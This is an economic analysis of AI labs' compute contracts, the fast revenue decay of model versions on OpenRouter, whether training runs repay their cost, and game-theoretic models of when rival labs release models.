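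Rijo reports that Anthropic's computing under short-term commitments came to $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its computing and infrastructure bill for the quarter. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same chips for half the price, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of losing $567 million.

This gap can help a lab decide how much capacity to commit to. Suppose one megawatt of capacity costs $14 million a year on a long contract and $40 million at short notice. The long contract costs $14 million whether or not the lab needs the capacity, and saves it $40 million if it does. The contract is therefore worth signing if the chance of needing the capacity is above 14/40, or 35 percent. With the five-year prices in the table, the threshold is between 24 and 47 percent.

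A lab also has to stay solvent in a year of weak growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it could still pay its suppliers. Planning this way can lead a lab to commit to less computing power than the cheapest mix of contracts would include, and to pay more for chips when demand is strong.

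### Can capacity keep a rival out?

In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), the economist Avinash Dixit asked whether an established firm can discourage a competitor by building capacity first. Once the firm has paid for capacity, it pays only for production on each extra sale, while an entrant must pay for capacity too. Without that investment, threatening to flood the market isn't enough, because the firm might not want to carry out the threat once the competitor has arrived.

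Suppose again that P = 1 − Q. Capacity costs 0.4 per unit, serving is free and an entrant must also pay a fixed cost of 0.015. A lab that did not expect entry would buy 0.3 units of capacity. An entrant would then add 0.15 and earn 0.0225 before its fixed cost, so it would enter, and the first lab's profit would be 0.045. If the first lab instead buys 0.4, an entrant could add only 0.1 and earn 0.01, which is less than its fixed cost. The entrant stays out and the first lab earns 0.08. The first lab's threat to use all 0.4 is credible because it would want to do so even if the entrant came.

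This changes if the lab can resell its capacity for the full 0.4 per unit. Every chip it used to serve a customer would then cost it 0.4 in lost resale revenue, the same amount the entrant pays for a chip. Each lab would supply 0.2, and the entrant would earn 0.04, well above its fixed cost. In this example, the first lab can deter entry only if it can recover less than about 42 percent of what it paid.

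Computing power did not meet that condition in 2026. SpaceX was renting chips to Anthropic and Google, Meta was preparing a similar business, and short-notice prices were two to four times those of five-year contracts. A lab whose contracts let it sublet would have lost money by using its chips to flood the market. A glut of chips would lower their resale value, but it would also let an entrant rent them cheaply.

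Matsuoka is more pessimistic about entrants. He estimates that running a paid-off older chip costs $0.054 per petabyte of data read from memory, while a buyer of new chips in 2026 pays $0.174 in total. An owner of old chips can therefore profit at a price between the two, where an entrant would lose money. But if the old chips rent for more than that price, their owner would earn more by renting them out. The advantage also belongs to the chips' owner, which is often a cloud company rather than a lab.

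A large contract can hurt rivals more directly by leaving less for them to buy. Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme could take up to 40 percent of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank when it first filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, so estimates varied widely. Forlini counted up to $567 billion and Kahn up to $750 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Of that $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments continue until 2045.

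The largest contracts differ in how firmly they bind the company. The terms below come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
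| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX commitment is about as large as Google's but much less binding, because Anthropic can end it by giving notice. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay around $9 billion over the notice period. SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity when it needs it most.

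About half of the $900.9 billion is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by 30 September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic can end some of these leases or is bound by them only if the landlord gets financing or permits. AIStockWire's own count, which excludes data-centre leases, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

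Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Forlini notes that Anthropic has warned they could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has therefore begun to lease capacity in data centres that partners will run for it, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

### Customers who can leave

Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay for what they use. Many can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, which would cover 15 percent of what it owes suppliers in the year starting in October. It offers companies lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which passes some of its own commitment on to them.

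Anthropic could keep paying for a while even if sales stopped growing. Sean puts its cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at $146.7 billion, about twice the amount due in the first year. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out Anthropic's plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses.

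The later bills are larger, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. To pay the later bills without raising that share, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter pace.

### What is known of OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts are larger than Anthropic's, but outsiders know less about them. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic on the same basis. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of OpenAI's total and Microsoft for $250 billion. Public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion, or 94 percent, of its contracts. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, firms know each other's capacity before they set prices, whereas Anthropic can see the size of OpenAI's contracts but not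 how firmly they commit OpenAI to buy.

OpenAI's plans have also changed quickly. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. These are spending plans, so they should not be added to the signed contracts. Suppliers also have to raise money. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $20 billion and said in November that the contract was fully funded.

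Cape Fear Advisors cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. At that rate, its signed contracts are worth about fifteen times its yearly revenue, compared with about ten times for Anthropic. Part of this difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not.

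### When demand misses the forecast

Suppose two labs expect demand of P = 1 − Q and capacity costs 0.25 per unit. By Kreps and Scheinkman's result, each signs for 0.25. Demand then turns out differently, with every buyer willing to pay 0.25 less or more than the labs expected:

| Demand | Price | Revenue per lab | Owed to suppliers | Left for training and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
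| As expected | 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Higher | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 |

In the low case, both labs keep selling everything they can because they owe their suppliers the same amount either way. The price halves, and nothing is left for the next model. With flexible contracts, each lab would have cut its capacity to about 0.17, and the price would have fallen only to 0.42.

Moving chips to training limits how far prices fall. If a unit of capacity is worth 0.3 to a lab in training, the lab won't sell it to customers for less, and prices end up between 0.34 and 0.40 instead of at 0.25. The lab then has more chips for training than it planned, but it still has to pay its suppliers and researchers in cash. Whether it should train more depends on why demand fell. If customers left for a better model, the spare chips can help it catch up. If people want less AI from every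 lab, the next model will earn less too.

Outside financing may also shrink when sales do. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Subletting unused computing power would help little in a general slump, because other labs would have spare chips too.

If demand is higher than expected, the labs in the example raise their prices. Real labs rarely change list prices, so they may instead limit use, rent chips at short notice, or take chips from training. Taking a fifth of the chips from a six-month training run would stretch it to seven and a half months. Moving chips this way protects current sales but risks delaying the next model.

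Greater efficiency can create spare capacity even when use is growing. A lab that learns to serve the same requests with 20 percent fewer chips still has to pay for all its chips, so it gains only if it finds another use for the ones it has freed. Matsuoka estimates that if efficiency improves 30 percent a year, the industry's token use has to roughly double every year for four years to pay for the data centres companies have announced. If efficiency improves only 15 percent a year, token use has to grow 1.6-fold a year. Both estimates depend on the prices of the best models holding up.

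## How fast a trained model loses revenue, and whether it repays its cost

Labs owe their computing suppliers payments for years, but the models that fund those payments start losing customers within months. A training run repays its cost only if the model earns enough before customers leave it.

### Obsolescence, falling revenue and retirement

A model's weights do not wear out the way a delivery van does. A version from 2024 works today exactly as it did when it was released, so if it loses value, the cause is obsolescence, meaning that better rivals have appeared.

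An obsolete version can lose most of its market share and still earn as much revenue as before if the market has grown enough. The lab decides separately when to retire a version. It can keep serving one that few people want, or free up chips by withdrawing one that still has paying users.

Zhang and colleagues measure a version's obsolescence by the fall in its share of revenue. Market growth raises the revenue of every version on sale, so it doesn't affect the shares.

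### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

The study reconstructs weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace, mostly from 437 archived copies of its public rankings. It covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each version's tokens by its list prices to get its revenue, and left out free versions. They combined results from many benchmarks into one capability score, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale.

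A version's revenue share usually rises for a few weeks while developers build it into their software, so Zhang and colleagues measure from week four. They call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of available models when it arrived, and 62 such versions had at least 26 weeks of data. The median one had lost half of its week-four share after twelve more weeks and three quarters after twenty. After a year, it kept about 4 percent of that share.

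Other ways of measuring the loss give similar results. Following each version separately gives a decline of 0.070 log points a week, which halves its share in ten weeks. The 28 frontier versions still on sale at week 52 had lost about 91 percent of their share, but this figure leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost share faster. Zhang and colleagues settle on a loss of 96 percent a year (3.2 log points), within a range of 91 to 97 percent (2.4 to 3.6 log points).

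Labs keep serving a version long after it has lost most of its peak share. Among 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median service life was 16 months. Developers typically announced a version's retirement after 11 months, when it had 2.5 percent of its peak share left and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. An accountant who wrote off a version's cost evenly over 16 months would still value it at half that cost after eight months, when its share is typically below a tenth of its peak.

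### What happens to the dollars

OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold while those 28 surviving versions went from week four to week 52, so the median version's revenue fell by only 8 percent. For example, if the marketplace took in $100 million a month at the start, a version with a 10 percent share would earn $10 million a month. By week 52 the marketplace would take in $1.2 billion a month, and a 0.77 percent share would earn $9.2 million.

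Most labs can't count on that much growth. Zhang and colleagues estimate total revenue growth at 1.1 log points a year for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic, or about 3-fold and 4.5-fold. In a market growing at those rates, the median version would lose 67 to 78 percent of its dollar revenue in its first year.

These rates also come from buyers who switch more easily than most, though Zhang and colleagues expect users of the labs' own apps to leave old versions at least as fast. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, which suggests that customers outside OpenRouter also switch versions quickly. But some of those customers moved from one Claude model to the next, so Anthropic kept their revenue.

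### Who takes the lost share

A lab loses less when customers leave one of its models for that model's successor than when they leave for a rival. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparable rival models came out in the same weeks, so the successor may not account for all of the loss.

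Comparing a version's share before and after each rival release doesn't show whether the releases cause its decline. A version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after a comparable rival arrived, and by 0.24 in the rare periods without a comparable release nearby. The four leading versions the study follows in detail each faced 48 to 74 comparable rivals over their lives, and buyers take weeks to respond, so the effects of different releases overlap.

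Zhang and colleagues instead looked at who gained. In their demand model, a version's share is its appeal to buyers divided by the total appeal of everything on offer. They assumed that a version's appeal stays constant if it is at least 26 weeks old and its price hasn't changed. If those old versions together lose 5 percent of their share in a week, total appeal must have risen by about 5 percent, and any other unchanged version should also lose about 5 percent of its share. They then divided that loss among the products whose appeal had grown.

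By this accounting, newer versions from rivals took 84 percent of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, and the developer's own newer versions took 14 percent. Another 6 percent went to the outside option, here mostly free versions and small models. Minor offsets bring the total down to 100. Price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

The basic model probably understates the share of the loss that goes to a lab's own successors, because it assumes that Claude users are no more likely than other buyers to move to another Claude model. When Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption, own successors accounted for about 36 percent of the loss and rivals for 79 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the old version also became more attractive relative to its developer's other models, which offset some of the loss.

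The four-fifths estimate for the rivals' part is uncertain. With only 28 versions, its 95 percent interval runs from 63 to 112 percent. The estimate also depends on the assumption about old versions. If the comparison group includes only versions at least a year old, the rivals' part drops to 53 percent, and most of the rest becomes an unexplained decline in the version's own appeal. Rivals still take more than half in all these variants.

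### A formula for the decay

The same demand model predicts how fast a version should lose share. Let kᵢ be the capability of version i, and θ the strength of buyers' response to capability. Leaving out price and other features, the version's share is

sᵢ = exp(θkᵢ) / Σ exp(θkₘ),

where the sum covers everything on offer. Its logarithm is

ln sᵢ = θkᵢ − ln Σ exp(θkₘ).

The first term never changes, because the version's weights are fixed. If all the alternatives improve at a rate g, the second term grows at θ times g times the alternatives' combined share, which is 1 − sᵢ. The version's share therefore decays at the rate

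θ(1 − sᵢ)g.

A model version loses market share faster if buyers care more about capability or if the alternatives improve faster. It loses share more slowly if it already has much of the market, because the improving alternatives then make up less of it.

Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability. The frontier advances by g = 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a frontier version's average share is 1.6 percent. The formula therefore gives 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year, a loss of 94 percent. In the accounting, which uses neither θ nor g, other products took 2.56 log points, about 8 percent less. Both numbers come from OpenRouter, so their agreement supports the formula only for buyers there.

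A harder test is whether the formula can tell fast decay from slow. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues estimated θ separately for each. Seven of them show the range of results, in log points per week:

| Use | Share of tokens | Predicted decay | Measured decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Science | 10.3% | 0.039 | 0.047 |
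| Role-play | 9.7% | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.019 |

Across all twelve, measured decay averaged 0.96 times the prediction, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.10. When the researchers repeated the test on versions released after May 2025, using values of θ from earlier data, the ratio was 1.03, with a wider interval of 0.63 to 1.38. So the formula works well on average, though it misses by more than a third in programming and role-play.

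The formula fails for translation, where it predicts a loss of about 81 percent a year and the researchers measured none. New users kept adopting a version for most of its first year, so its average share of translation rose from 1.6 percent shortly after launch to 3.0 percent around a year later. Versions more than a year old still handled 12 percent of translation tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2 percent in programming. Translation does show some decay when measured from each version's peak instead of from week four, but only 35 percent of what the formula predicts. Measuring from the peak also raises decay in the typical use to 1.6 times its prediction, so no single starting point suits every use.

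The test also depends on which data are used to estimate θ. Zhang and colleagues used the period up to May 2025, when OpenRouter listed every model within each use. Including later data lowers θ for programming from 3.03 to 1.93, and the predicted decay to about 0.038, less than half the measured rate. They argue that the later data distort the estimate because the lists show only the fifty largest models. That is a reasonable argument for using the earlier data, but the close match across uses depends on that choice.

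### What a billion-dollar run has to earn

The margin on a model's expected lifetime use has to cover its training cost, as Banerjee and Wang note in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026). Earnings from later years count for less because money is worth less the later it arrives. If a lab earns $2 above its serving cost on every million tokens, it must serve 500 trillion tokens to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run. That is about three weeks of OpenRouter's entire traffic in October 2026.

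A lab can judge early whether a version is likely to get there. Let R be the version's run-rate at week four, m its gross margin and C its training cost. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as

m · M · R ≥ C.

M converts the early run-rate into lifetime revenue. It is the sum of the typical version's declining weekly share, raised for market growth, with later revenue discounted at 10 percent a year. If the market grows by 1 log point a year, M is 0.53, so a version's lifetime revenue is about what it would earn in half a year at its week-four pace. If growth is 1.5 log points, M is 0.65.

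For a $1 billion run and a margin of 60 percent, R has to be at least 1/(0.6 × 0.65) = $2.6 billion in the faster-growing market and 1/(0.6 × 0.53) = $3.1 billion in the slower one. About a month after launch, customers must therefore be spending some $220 million to $260 million a month on that one version. The required run-rate is higher if margins are thin or the market stops growing:

| Gross margin | No market growth | 2.7-fold a year | 4.5-fold a year | 12.6-fold a year |
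|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4.2bn | $3.1bn | $2.6bn | $1.4bn |
| 44% | $5.7bn | $4.3bn | $3.5bn | $1.9bn |
| 30% | $8.3bn | $6.3bn | $5.1bn | $2.8bn |

The lower margins may be more realistic. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) put OpenAI's at about 30 percent in late 2025.

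Even at a margin of 30 percent, a model version that brings in $3 billion roughly repays a billion-dollar training run. In mid-2025, $3 billion was about 30 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $10 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it was less than 5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion. One popular version could therefore repay such a run at a leading lab.

Zhang and colleagues found estimates of the final training run's cost for ten private model versions. At a 60 percent margin, the versions' lifetime gross profit ranged from 0.1 to 28 times that cost. The median was 2.6, so the typical version in this small group repaid its final run, though most of the cost estimates were rough.

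Repaying all the research behind a model is much harder than repaying its final training run, because final runs take only a small part of research computing. If a lab spends $10 billion on research computing, including $1 billion on the final run, and one version has to repay all of it, that version's revenue run-rate has to reach $26 billion to $31 billion at a 60 percent margin.

### Profitable models at a company that loses money

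Dario Amodei argues that each model can be profitable even when the company loses money. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example in February 2026. A lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, leaving a profit of $2 billion after the cost of training. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion.

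Dubach quotes an earlier version with smaller numbers. A model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the year after, while the lab spends $1 billion on the next model. The lab loses $100 million in the first year and $800 million in the second, although the first model has earned twice its training cost.

Whether the lab in these examples loses money depends on how fast training costs grow. In the first example, each dollar spent on training returns $3 after serving costs, but the next model costs ten times as much. The lab could pay for the next model out of current earnings if costs grew no more than threefold. If they doubled each year, roughly the recent pace for the most expensive known runs, the lab would have $1 billion left over. If they grew 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, it would fall $0.5 billion short. A company can therefore lose money even when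 its last model was a good investment.

Patel objected that a lab can't choose to stop training and keep the profit, because without a new model its margins would last about two months. With revenue of $4 billion a year and a 75 percent margin, Amodei's model returns $250 million a month. Two months of returns would cover half of the training cost, and the model needs four months to break even.

OpenRouter's data suggest that a model takes longer than Patel's two months to lose its revenue, but earns a much smaller profit than Amodei's. If $4 billion is the model's run-rate at week four, it would return $1.2 billion over its life in a market that doesn't grow, and $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion if the market grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year. That leaves $0.2 billion to $1.0 billion after the training cost, so the model still repays its cost.

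Amodei expects companies to become profitable when training costs level off. In another example, a lab buys $100 billion of computing a year and uses half for research and half to serve customers. The customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. If revenue is only $100 billion, the lab still owes the same amount for computing and breaks even. Serving customers then takes only a third of the computing, which leaves two thirds for research.

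That example, which Amodei described as a projection a year or two ahead, assumes a margin of 67 percent on serving. At PitchBook's 44 percent, $50 billion of computing would support only about $89 billion of revenue, and the lab would lose $11 billion. A lab that splits its computing spending evenly between research and serving needs a serving margin of at least 50 percent to break even, not counting staff pay.

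### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. In March 2026, they raised their estimate of serving costs after receiving new information, which lowered the margin. The revised figures are:

| Item | Estimate |
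|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | About $2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | About $5 billion |

The gross margin was about 30 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 45 percent. Staff, marketing and administration used up the remaining $2 billion or so, before any research spending. On these figures, GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the same pace to earn back the $5 billion, more than twice as long as it lasted as OpenAI's leading model. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short time in that position to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

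Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving cost in 2025. If OpenAI counts that cost as marketing, its gross profit on paying customers rises to as much as $4 billion, which is still less than its research spending.

The study and Amodei's example include different costs. The $5 billion covers everything OpenAI spent on research over four months, including salaries, failed experiments and work on later models. Amodei's example includes only the cost of training a model. If GPT-5's final run took a tenth of the $5 billion, in line with its share of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, the gross profit would have covered the cost of that run four times over. GPT-5 could therefore have repaid the cost of its own training without covering the research that made it possible.

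Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they could not cleanly assign research to one model. They counted only research done after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, although GPT-5 also built on earlier work. Their revenue figure is also imprecise, because it includes sales of older models such as GPT-4o but leaves out whatever GPT-5 earned after December. Even so, modest changes to either figure wouldn't close the $3 billion gap.

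### Why a lab invests in a series of versions

Labs can spread the cost of one base model over several versions. If a $1 billion base supports four versions that each need another $100 million of post-training, the total is $1.4 billion, or $350 million per version. At a 60 percent margin, one month after launch each version would need an annual run-rate of only about $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion to repay its cost. Spreading the cost helps only if each version brings in new revenue. Customers who move from the lab's old version to its new one add no revenue, unless they would otherwise have left for a rival.

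Some of what the spending buys also outlasts the base model, because data, methods and software carry over into the next one. To measure how long this advantage lasts, Zhang and colleagues studied 47 occasions when a developer's own release sharply improved its position against the five leading developers. On average, the developer's lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. Depending on how large an improvement has to be to count, leads shrank by about 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, which is a fifth to a sixth of the rate for a single version.

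These estimates are much less precise than those for versions. The 90 percent interval for the main estimate runs from 0.17 to 1.42, and the interval for larger jumps alone includes zero decay. The developers also kept releasing models during the year, so the slow decline describes labs that kept paying for research. But the formula implies that a lab with 27 percent of the market would decline much faster if it stopped releasing models, losing about 2.07 log points a year, or 87 percent of its share.

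How well a lab's research pays therefore depends on how much of it carries over into later models, which no lab discloses. Zhang and colleagues tested several assumptions about that share for 2025, using outside estimates of each company's spending. They subtracted the cost of serving users and the year's loss of model value from revenue. If all research computing went into individual model versions, OpenAI fell short by $3.2 billion and Anthropic by $1.6 billion. If only a tenth did, and the rest lost value at 0.65 log points a year, the shortfalls were $0.6 billion and $0.2 billion. Excluding the cost of serving free users turns OpenAI's shortfall into a surplus, but none of these figures include staff costs.

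Anthropic's 2026 accounts look better. The research firm Sacra, citing Anthropic's filing, reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months, so revenue covered nearly all of the company's operating costs, including research on its next models. Growth made this much easier, since third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of financing instruments.

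If that growth slows, Anthropic can't protect its profit for long by cutting research while its rivals continue. Labs would lose far less if they all stopped research together. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, each would lose about 41 percent of its share in a year as open-weight models and other outside options kept improving.

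## When to release a model while rivals are doing the same

A lab decides when to start training, when to stop, and when to release, and it knows more about its rivals at each step. It has to start months before anyone can use the model. It can leave the stopping date open during the run, because it saves copies of the weights and can measure whether the model is still improving. It can move the release date by days. A lab that starts a seven-month run in January does not know what its rivals will be selling in August. In August it can try their models, and then stop post-training early, continue for three more weeks, or hold a finished model until a rival releases one.

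### Racing to be first

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would, to stop a rival from acting first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how such a race ends when two firms can watch each other. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, illustrate the race with a technology that costs 20,000 to adopt at the start and gets 21 percent cheaper each year. A firm earns 440 a year while it is the only adopter, and each earns 300 once both have adopted. The interest rate is 10 percent.

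The second firm to adopt only has to compare the savings from waiting with the profit it gives up, so it adopts after 13.0 years. A firm that was certain to be first would adopt after 11.4 years and end up with 611 in today's money, compared with 577 for the second firm. But the second firm could do better by adopting just before the first, which would then want to adopt even earlier. The race stops at 10.1 years, when adoption is so expensive that going first is also worth only 577, a result Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization. The threat of preemption brings the first adoption forward by more than a year and removes the advantage of being first.

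The firms don't race if they have to fix their dates in advance, as in Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). With the same numbers, one firm adopts after 11.4 years, the other after 13.0, and the first keeps its 611. The second firm gains nothing by adopting first, because its rival would still adopt at 11.4 years and leave it too little time as the only adopter. Starting a training run in secret is closer to this game, while choosing a release date for a finished model is closer to Fudenberg and Tirole's.

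A visible head start in training could still make a rival give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can be enough if the firm behind cannot leapfrog the leader. AI labs can leapfrog, because a later training run uses better methods and sometimes better chips. They also rarely know how far a rival has got. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model this in *Preemption Games with Private Information* by giving each firm private information that changes as its research advances.

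### Replacing a model that still sells

A lab with a successful model on sale has a reason to wait. Suppose the old model earns $6 billion a year and a new one would earn $10 billion in its place. Releasing the new model would add $4 billion for this lab, but $10 billion for a newcomer with nothing to replace. If a release costs $5 billion, only the newcomer would go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect, or cannibalization.

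A rival's release weakens the replacement effect. Suppose the rival's new model would cut the earnings of the lab's current model to $1 billion, while the lab's own new model would earn $7 billion in competition with the rival's. Releasing the new model then adds $6 billion and is worth the cost. A lab can therefore have good reason to hold back a finished model while its current one sells well, and to release it as soon as a rival releases one.

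Firms in other industries have also had to weigh preempting rivals against cannibalizing their own products. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to preempt them, but still moved later. Cannibalization explained at least 51 percent of the delay. By contrast, Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) recount their earlier result that an established firm facing possible entrants should launch earlier than it would without competition, even after counting what it loses on its old product.

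Waiting can also produce a better product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each release one product as a technology steadily improves. Sometimes the firms race, but if buyers differ enough in what they will pay for quality, one firm enters early with a weaker product and the other keeps developing, enters later and earns more. In one example, where both firms' profits grow in proportion to the difference in quality, the second firm waits ten years at an interest rate of 10 percent. No AI lab waits that long, because its rivals, unlike the firms in the paper, keep releasing new models.

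### A game with repeated releases

Zhang and colleagues model labs that can release again and again. They begin with one lab whose rivals stand still. Its unreleased capability grows at a rate g, and a release costs F. Let G(Δ) be the extra yearly profit from replacing the current version with one that is better by Δ. At an interest rate r, releasing now is worth G/r − F. Waiting raises that value, because the improvement grows, but it also postpones the profit. The two effects balance when

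g · G′(Δ) = r · [G(Δ) − rF],

where G′ is the extra profit from a slightly larger improvement. G counts only what the new version adds to the old one's profit, so the replacement effect is already in it. A higher release cost leads to larger and rarer releases.

In the full game there are two identical labs and an open-weight alternative. Each month runs as follows:

1. The research frontier advances by about 0.09 standard deviations of capability.
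2. Both labs simultaneously choose to release or wait.
3. A lab that releases pays F, and its version is then at the frontier. A lab that waits falls another month behind.
4. Buyers divide among the two labs and the open-weight alternative according to the demand system that Zhang and colleagues estimated on OpenRouter, and each lab keeps 60 percent of its revenue as profit.

A lab's strategy specifies whether to release for every combination of the two labs' distances from the frontier, up to 36 months. Zhang and colleagues computed the best strategy for one lab given the other's, then the reverse, and repeated this until neither strategy changed.

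Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year in this market and a release costs $600 million. With the estimated demand, a lab three months behind the frontier has 33 percent of the market if its rival is two months behind. Releasing a model would raise its share to 50 percent and add about $870 million of profit in the first month, more than the release costs. A lab only one month behind already has 44 percent, and releasing would add about $300 million a month. That lab would need two months to cover the cost, so it may do better to wait for a larger improvement.

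### Why neither lab keeps pace

The demand system makes it unattractive for rivals to improve at the same steady speed, because a lab gets a larger average share by alternating between leading and trailing. In early 2026, a typical leading developer on OpenRouter had 27 percent of the market. If it moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, or three to four months of frontier progress, its share would rise to 46 percent. If it fell 0.3 standard deviations behind, its share would drop to 14 percent. A lab that spent half its time in each position would average 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for one that always stayed level.

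Profit is convex in capability. The curvature of the share s is θ²s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), which is positive for any share below one half; θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability. Labs that could adjust their capability gradually would therefore never settle at the same level. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a lab 0.3 ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier, while a lab 0.3 behind invests almost nothing.

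The effect is weaker with only two labs, as in the release game. Each lab would have about 41 percent when level, 61 percent when ahead and 23 percent when behind, and the average of the last two is 42 percent. The cost of each release is then a more important reason to release larger improvements less often, since a lab that released tiny improvements would pay it every time.

### How often the labs release

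When the game has a stable solution, the labs take turns. One releases and leads, its version ages, and then the other overtakes it. They never release in the same month. How fast they alternate depends on the release cost:

| Release cost, as a share of yearly market revenue | Releases per lab per year | Lead changes per year | Months from rival's release to own | Cartel's releases per lab | Planner's releases per lab |
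|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – | – | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |

Between 1 and 3 percent, the search finds no equilibrium because each lab keeps changing its best strategy in response to the other's, in a repeating cycle. A game of this kind always has an equilibrium if labs may choose at random between releasing and waiting, but Zhang and colleagues considered only non-random strategies. Their model therefore doesn't predict how often labs release in that range.

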